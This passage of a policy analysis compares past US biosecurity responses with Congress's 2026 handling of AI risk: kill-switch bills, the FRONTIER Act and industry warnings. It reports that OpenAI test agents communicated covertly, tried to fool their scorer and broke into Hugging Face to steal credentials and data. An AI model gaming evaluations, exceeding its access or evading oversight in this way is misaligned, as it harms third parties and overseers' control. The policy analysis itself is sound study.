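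NIAID was defending its own budget, but its figures are good evidence against a fall anywhere near 47%. They give more support to the scientists' complaint that priorities had shifted toward biodefense. The number of biodefense projects NIAID supported rose from 95 in 2001 to an estimated 887 in 2005, while the number of other projects barely changed, from 3,242 to 3,280. More than 750 specialists objected that the government had prioritized the wrong part of their field, but they had no visible effect on the size of the biodefense budget.

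### COVID-19

DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, although it had killed more than 2.3 million people by the time they published their paper in early 2021. It was harmful and fairly rare, but it spread across the whole world and wasn't sudden. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first American case came on 20 January. By 7 January, the CDC had set up a team to manage the response, weeks before most of the public was worried.

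COVID-19 still took over the agenda. The paper compares outbreaks since 1995 with the number of times members of Congress mentioned the diseases in the Congressional Record. It reports that an increase of 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with about 70% more entries. If the model's coefficients are logarithms, as is usual, the increase was closer to a doubling. Congress also acted fast, enacting 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief act.

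All of these laws dealt with the emergency at hand by paying for tests and treatment, supporting businesses and households, or relaxing the rules of existing programmes. None was designed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that the crisis interfered with learning because members of Congress were working remotely and had few chances to talk informally. The researchers expected broader reform once the pandemic receded.

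A slower threat had earlier produced more preparation. From 2003, the H5N1 strain of bird flu infected people in Asia, but never more than 120 a year, and it did not become a pandemic. Cases accumulated gradually, giving officials time to plan. They reconsidered how the government should organise itself in a health emergency and changed the liability rules for vaccine makers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted nearly $8 billion in spending on pandemic and avian flu. This is evidence against the premise that a disaster has to come first, though the officials who acted had lived through the anthrax letters only a few years before.

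Some of the expected reform did follow COVID-19. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House (Malone News, *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*). By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*). These staff coordinated the many agencies and advised senior officials on the science. Spending across several departments peaked in 2024.

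### What changed after January 2025

Much of this changed within about a year of President Trump's return to office. Some of the policies in the table owed as much to worry about AI as to the pandemic.

| In place by the end of 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| White House biosecurity team of up to 30 | shrank rapidly; at times nobody worked only on biosecurity |
| White House pandemic office | lost all its staff; revived in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa |
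| Health security unit at the National Security Council | closed |
| 2023 order on AI, with biological safeguards | revoked |
| 2024 policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA | revision due in August 2025, still missing a year later |
| 2024 policy on risky biological research | replaced in July 2026 |
| Federal biosecurity spending | fell slightly in 2025; administration proposed further cuts |

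The White House filled some of the gaps with rotating temporary staff. Former officials said these included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little background in the subject. Reorganisations also broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

The accounts of staffing come mainly from four anonymous former officials, and people who have left an administration may judge it harshly. But the White House did not address questions about the staffing changes. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said on the record that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He is attached to the office, but he was well placed to know what it did.

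The administration believed it was addressing biological danger. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research, directing officials to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, replace the 2024 policy on risky experiments, and revise the rules on DNA screening. The reasoning rests on a theory the administration has embraced, that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory doing gain-of-function research. If so, the government had been paying for the kind of research that can cause a pandemic, and ending that funding is a form of biosecurity.

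The replacement policy appeared in July 2026, long after the order's deadline. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the old rules relied mainly on a list of organisms, whereas the new ones can apply to any biological agent. They prohibit federal funding for experiments that are likely to make an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat and whose results could seriously harm society. Borderline projects may continue after a review that includes an independent body. Institutions must check all their life sciences research against the criteria, and those that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

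Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the government should protect Americans, "not fund research that could put them at risk", according to *Daily Brief 7/29/26* (2026), an issue of MAHA Daily Brief, a newsletter sympathetic to his programme. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, stressed enforcement and independent review. Some scientists replied that the policy was vague and could impede legitimate work, including research on defences against the same pathogens.

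A White House official told the Post that Biden's DNA screening policy had been inadequate and technically limited, despite all the staff who had worked on it. That may be true, because more specialists don't guarantee a better rule, but it doesn't explain why a stronger version was still missing a year after the deadline. One of the former officials blamed the loss of staff, saying the administration had "kneecapped themselves" in making policy that would last.

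Changes in biosecurity funding are harder to assess. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, concluded that the administration's latest budget request did not match its statements on biosecurity. It said that general cuts and reorganisations had eliminated important programmes and made spending less transparent, which worsens the problem that Sell and Watson faced. But Congress can reject the request, and funding has fallen only slightly from its 2024 peak, so biosecurity has lost a much larger share of its White House staff than of its money.

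### Why the community couldn't hold on

The biosecurity team broke up even though, in 2024, biosecurity had nearly everything that should protect a federal priority. It had decades of experience, specialists inside the White House, an office that Congress had created by law, and the recent example of a pandemic to make the stakes clear.

One weakness of the expert community was that its best access came through jobs that a president controls. Thirty specialists on the White House staff can influence policy daily, but only while a president wants them there. The 2022 law created the pandemic office without ensuring that anyone would work in it. A scientist who served in both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration told the Post that every change of administration interrupts this work, and that the latest had been especially disruptive.

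The agencies that share responsibility for biosecurity also have larger concerns, so when one of them reorganises, its biosecurity unit may disappear even though nobody decided that biosecurity matters less. Among the first to disappear was the White House team, whose job included noticing such losses.

The funding had a similar weakness. Lederberg's circle had tied biodefense to public health, and by 2014 almost nine-tenths of the civilian biodefense budget was for programmes with more than one purpose. This gave biodefense supporters throughout public health, but it also meant that a president who cut public health spending would cut biodefense too.

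The two crises created different sets of supporters. After 2001 the money went to laboratories, companies and state agencies, which had reasons to defend it every year. In 2020 most of the money went to relief, and the households and small businesses that received it had no continuing interest in pandemic preparedness. The White House office was created nearly three years after the outbreak began and had little time to win allies outside government.

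COVID-19 may also have damaged the experts' standing. After the anthrax letters, officials looked for an outside enemy and treated microbiologists as people who could protect the country. The administration attributes COVID-19 to a laboratory, which casts microbiologists who work on dangerous pathogens as part of the problem. That would explain why COVID-19 helped them less than the anthrax letters did, despite killing far more people. But the administration cut public health and science across the government, so biosecurity specialists might have lost their posts regardless of views on the virus's origin.

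By summer 2026 officials were paying attention again, mostly because of events. They had brought back the pandemic office in response to Ebola. AI models that could break into computer networks had made the White House more willing to oversee AI. OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called on Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies before another crisis. He could reopen the posts quickly, but the people who held them have left, and their successors would need time to learn how the agencies work.

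## The 2026 test: an AI incident, industry warnings and Congress

The first serious candidate for a focusing event in AI safety came in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into another company's computers. In September, people inside the leading AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe. Members of Congress already had relevant bills, and an election was weeks away.

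### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

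On 8 July OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They got into some internal datasets and obtained several service credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

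The investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, had six days on its premises and concentrated on a single week. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set these terms and that the whole episode lasted about two months. The investigators had to use one of the models that took part in the attack to sort through the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

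The break-in was a weak focusing event by Birkland's definition, although it was sudden and unusual. It injured nobody and did little economic damage, so people had to imagine what more capable agents might do. Officials also learned of it from the companies involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July.

### Two bills and a voluntary review

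Two days later, on 23 July, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on advanced AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026), from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create a legal duty to be able to shut AI systems down. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; LegiScan, 2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set broader rules for the largest developers.

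Press accounts disagree on the order of events. Virtualization Review's headline puts the kill switch bill before the breach, but Lieu and Moran introduced it a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Their draft is stamped 13 July, when the attack had begun but was not yet public. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had also already circulated a draft and collected comments from researchers and advocacy groups. So neither bill was a response to the break-in. Their sponsors had proposals ready when a problem appeared, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cites that week's escape as an example of what the public should hear about.

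It isn't clear that the AI Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to report the incident that Lieu and Moran used to promote their bill. The draft text excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Lieu and Moran could reply that the agents had left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face.

In early August the White House also introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. It shared an outline with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the terms, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get them. The review came only a few weeks after the break-in, but officials were already worried.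 On 12 June the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because the government thought their safeguards against cyberattacks were inadequate.

Lieu kept pressing for the bill, saying on television on 6 August that Congress needed to pass it in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the incident could prompt legislation. But most members of Congress showed little urgency until September.

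### A resignation, an essay and a presidential refusal

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In a widely shared thread on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

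The next day dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new regulatory agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Josh Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his Senate subcommittee was investigating the break-in. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day to ask for safety legislation, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." OpenAI was acting roughly as what Khanal and colleagues call a super policy entrepreneur, though one of its former employees had helped to open the window.

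On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He thought this had sped up progress since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that the damage was small, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

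Amodei proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with access like an employee's inside each leading company, which Anthropic would accept immediately;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government help where the law made coordination difficult;
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, including ways to check compliance.

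Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes committed him to nothing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. These promises were the quickest concrete result of the September alarm, but they were voluntary, and they gave opponents of legislation an argument. Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police". Amodei, however, had asked governments to make his first step compulsory for Anthropic's competitors.

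On 14 September, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and asked when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had ample power over the companies. He had previously said he favoured kill switches.

### The bills compared

Members of Congress had announced some of the bills in the news that month but not yet introduced them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* separates these from the bills already introduced.

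| Proposal | Main sponsors | Stage in mid-September | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | introduced 23 July | require audits, public safety plans and incident reports from large developers; let Commerce suspend dangerous development; override state laws on AI development for three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | introduced 23 July | require companies to be able to restrict or shut down their systems; let Homeland Security order them to do so |
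| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | already introduced | create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | blocked in the Senate on 16 September | require a kill switch that the company controls |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | announced 9 September | have NIST write guidance on finding, tracking and controlling agents |
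| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | announced 3 September | ban superintelligent AI permanently; pause advanced development for a time |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | no published text | require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm; allow government audits |

The main sponsors disagreed about who should be in charge. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. Lieu and Moran would give emergency power to Homeland Security, Obernolte and Trahan would give it to Commerce, and Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to do the testing. The Senate negotiators were considering a role for the federal courts. Each choice implies that AI is a different kind of problem, so months of debate had not settled how to frame it.

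The kill switch bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. If Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, the company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court, but a request to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

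The Senate draft mattered most because its negotiators included the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the draft's central idea as a "duty of care". Under the draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send in government auditors. Nobody had publicly defined "reasonable". The draft built on a bill that Thune and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in November 2023 and got through committee, so it too predated the crisis.

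### How the Senate talks stalled

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. One difficulty was that the draft would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own rules on AI risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard.

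Congress also had little time. When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, who could not see any AI measure getting a vote. Several Republican senators said that their policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

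On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that takes minutes but fails if one senator objects. He had chosen a narrow bill because he thought anything larger was impossible before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay.

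By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Legislation had seemed imminent 19 days earlier. Any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### The incident or the insiders?

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation did more to prompt the proposals than the break-in or METR's report. OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in on 21 July and METR's report appeared on 26 August, but the rush of proposals began on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. LaCasse notes that people with knowledge of the Senate talks told Semafor his resignation had largely motivated the bill. Congress's summer recess explains only some of the delay, because Congress returned on 14 September, according to The Straits Times, five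 days after the rush began.

However, much of what members did that week concerned the incident. Hawley's investigation was about it, Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about it, and Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it when they announced their bill on agents. Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote a letter asking for a vote on their own bill, in which they said recent attacks by groups of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for members of Congress, and the planned speakers included Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. Amodei's essay also relied on the investigators' report.

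Earlier warnings without an incident had achieved less. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor the Insight Forums led to a general AI law. On its own, the break-in drew attention to two bills already in preparation. Most likely, the break-in gave members an example and Coxon gave them a reason to use it that week. The approaching election and OpenAI's lobbying probably helped, but nobody can separate their effects.

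A resignation may also have been easier to understand than a technical report. The break-in injured no one, and explaining it meant explaining how companies test AI. Coxon had given up a job at a leading company to say something anyone could follow. "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher", the policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Wall Street Journal. Researchers had been testifying for years, so this isn't literally true, but it suggests that their testimony had reached only a few committee members and staff, while a public post reached nearly everyone in Congress at once.

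Some Republicans doubted Coxon's independence. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts with questions about whether he had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz still did not dismiss the risk. He was negotiating a safety bill at the time and called the subject "scary stuff" on television.

### What was missing in September

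In Kingdon's problem stream, members of both parties had come to believe that Congress should address loss of control over AI, though the president and the speaker disagreed. The policy stream had plenty of proposals but no agreed text. In the politics stream, there was little legislative time and no presidential support.

Kennedy's bill was already written, needed almost no floor time, and asked for something Trump had said he liked. It still failed because Kennedy sought unanimous consent, which saves time but lets any senator block a bill. The ordinary route requires 60 votes in the Senate for most bills. That is easier than unanimity, but it takes weeks of bargaining, which the negotiators had not finished.

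Time was probably the least important of the three. Congress had a second chance in the lame-duck session, but by 1 December it still had not enacted a safety bill, and Trahan was still rewriting hers. Lack of agreement was a more basic difficulty, and the draft's supporters could not fix it by consulting more AI researchers. Researchers can advise on how to test a model, but the dispute over whether California may keep its own rules is about federal power and business costs.

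Presidential opposition was harder still to overcome. Trump's posts implied that he would not sign new rules, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. His stance also affected the bargaining, because Republicans would be taking a political risk for a bill that might never become law. The study of 98 lobbying fights also found that the administration's position mattered far more than an advocate's resources. Solender notes that the parties have recently cooperated most often in crises, and cites laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the Capitol attack and COVID-19, but President Biden supported all three laws.

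### The arguments against acting quickly

Johnson made the argument about China most directly, telling CNN that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Reactions abroad gave him some support. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. If China will not slow down, an American pause would put the United States at a strategic disadvantage.

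This argument works best against Sanders's pause and Amodei's limits on pace, and is much weaker against incident reports or a working off switch, neither of which requires companies to build less capable models. Thune, who is also a Republican leader, said Congress could guard against the most serious dangers "without in any way" harming the country's position in the race. A ban on states' AI laws could appeal to people who want faster development, which is one reason the companies have sought a single national standard.

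Paul worried about badly written law. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That is a fair objection to a broad mandate, but Lieu and Moran partly answer it with their revenue and computing thresholds. Their bill also tells officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Even so, a hospital that uses a large company's model could still lose its software in an emergency.

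Trump's claim that the government already has enough power is also partly right, since the June directive against Anthropic showed that existing powers can stop a company. Lieu draws the opposite lesson from that case. Officials had to use a trade rule designed for other purposes, with no agreed threshold for danger and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Companies themselves might therefore prefer a law with defined steps and a right of appeal.

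Other critics thought the warnings served the companies that made them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that compulsory evaluation would burden new firms more than Anthropic, and that limits agreed among the largest developers would amount to a cartel. It also objects that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Those ties are a good reason for the government to choose or pay evaluators, but they don't undermine the main facts of the break-in, which OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, also acknowledged.

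The cartel argument is stronger against Amodei's second step than against the House bills, which place most duties on the largest developers and spare small ones. But such rules can later be extended to smaller companies, and a company that already has a large safety staff will find any audit easier.

### Why the response differed from 2001

The anthrax letters had led to lasting funding, and the Hugging Face break-in had not. This could be because the letters killed five people and the break-in killed nobody, or because President Bush wanted a large response while Trump called the wider danger a hoax. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

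The remedies also differed. After the letters, Congress mostly spent money, which won support from the recipients. The main AI bills of 2026 would instead impose duties on some of the country's most valuable companies. The public would benefit from these bills but is poorly organised, while the companies that would bear the costs have experienced lobbyists. Bioterrorism specialists never had to overcome a comparable industry.

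Even a president who wanted to act in 2026 would have had less to build on than in 2001. The health department in 2001 already had programmes it could enlarge within months, whereas the federal AI testing centre was small and had no basis in statute. Congress could have enlarged the centre without deciding who should control an off switch, but most of the September proposals were about new powers and duties.

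The source of the danger also mattered. In 2001 officials looked first for terrorists or a hostile state, so buying vaccine looked like national defence. The AI agents in 2026 belonged to an American company that the president regarded as part of a national contest with China. Regulating that company could therefore look like a concession to China.

### The midterms and the plans for 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres "weighed heavily on their choice of candidates". The quoted words are the roundup's summary of the result, not NBC's question. The figure is also weak evidence of a mandate for AI safety in particular, because it would count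 someone worried about a data centre's effect on local electricity bills alongside someone worried about extinction.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had been open to a select committee on AI with subpoena power. By November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it because it would take subjects away from them. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader instead of him, and Schumer had not given a view. A new committee might reduce the confusion over who is responsible for AI, but the chairs who would lose subjects to it will help decide whether to create it.

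A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties. It plans to help write bills and to act as a rapid-response group, using members' contacts to find out what went wrong after an incident. A caucus can't compel a company to answer, so after another break-in it would depend on the same companies for information.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act in ways that many safety advocates wanted. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That could unite more Democrats behind the bill but lose its Republican sponsor.

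On 30 November, Amodei offered Congress his own outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. The first two closely resemble the existing bills. A legal speed limit would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, and the China argument would be strongest against it.

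The election gave supporters of regulation more time and control of the committees, but Trump can still veto their bills. Democrats will be about 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. They also lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. They can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's approval, so investigations are likely to come sooner than a law.

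### What had become law

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the proposals in the table. The federal review of new models and the companies' promises to admit evaluators remained voluntary. No federal law yet required a developer to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

California had gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and another creating a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch, which was a requirement in a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

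In Congress, the AI measures with the best immediate prospects were about chip exports. After a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia raised suspicions of Chinese espionage, members of both parties wanted to use the annual defence bill to tighten limits on sales to China. Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea. The measures targeted a foreign adversary and would be part of a must-pass bill, but they too still had no final text on 1 December.
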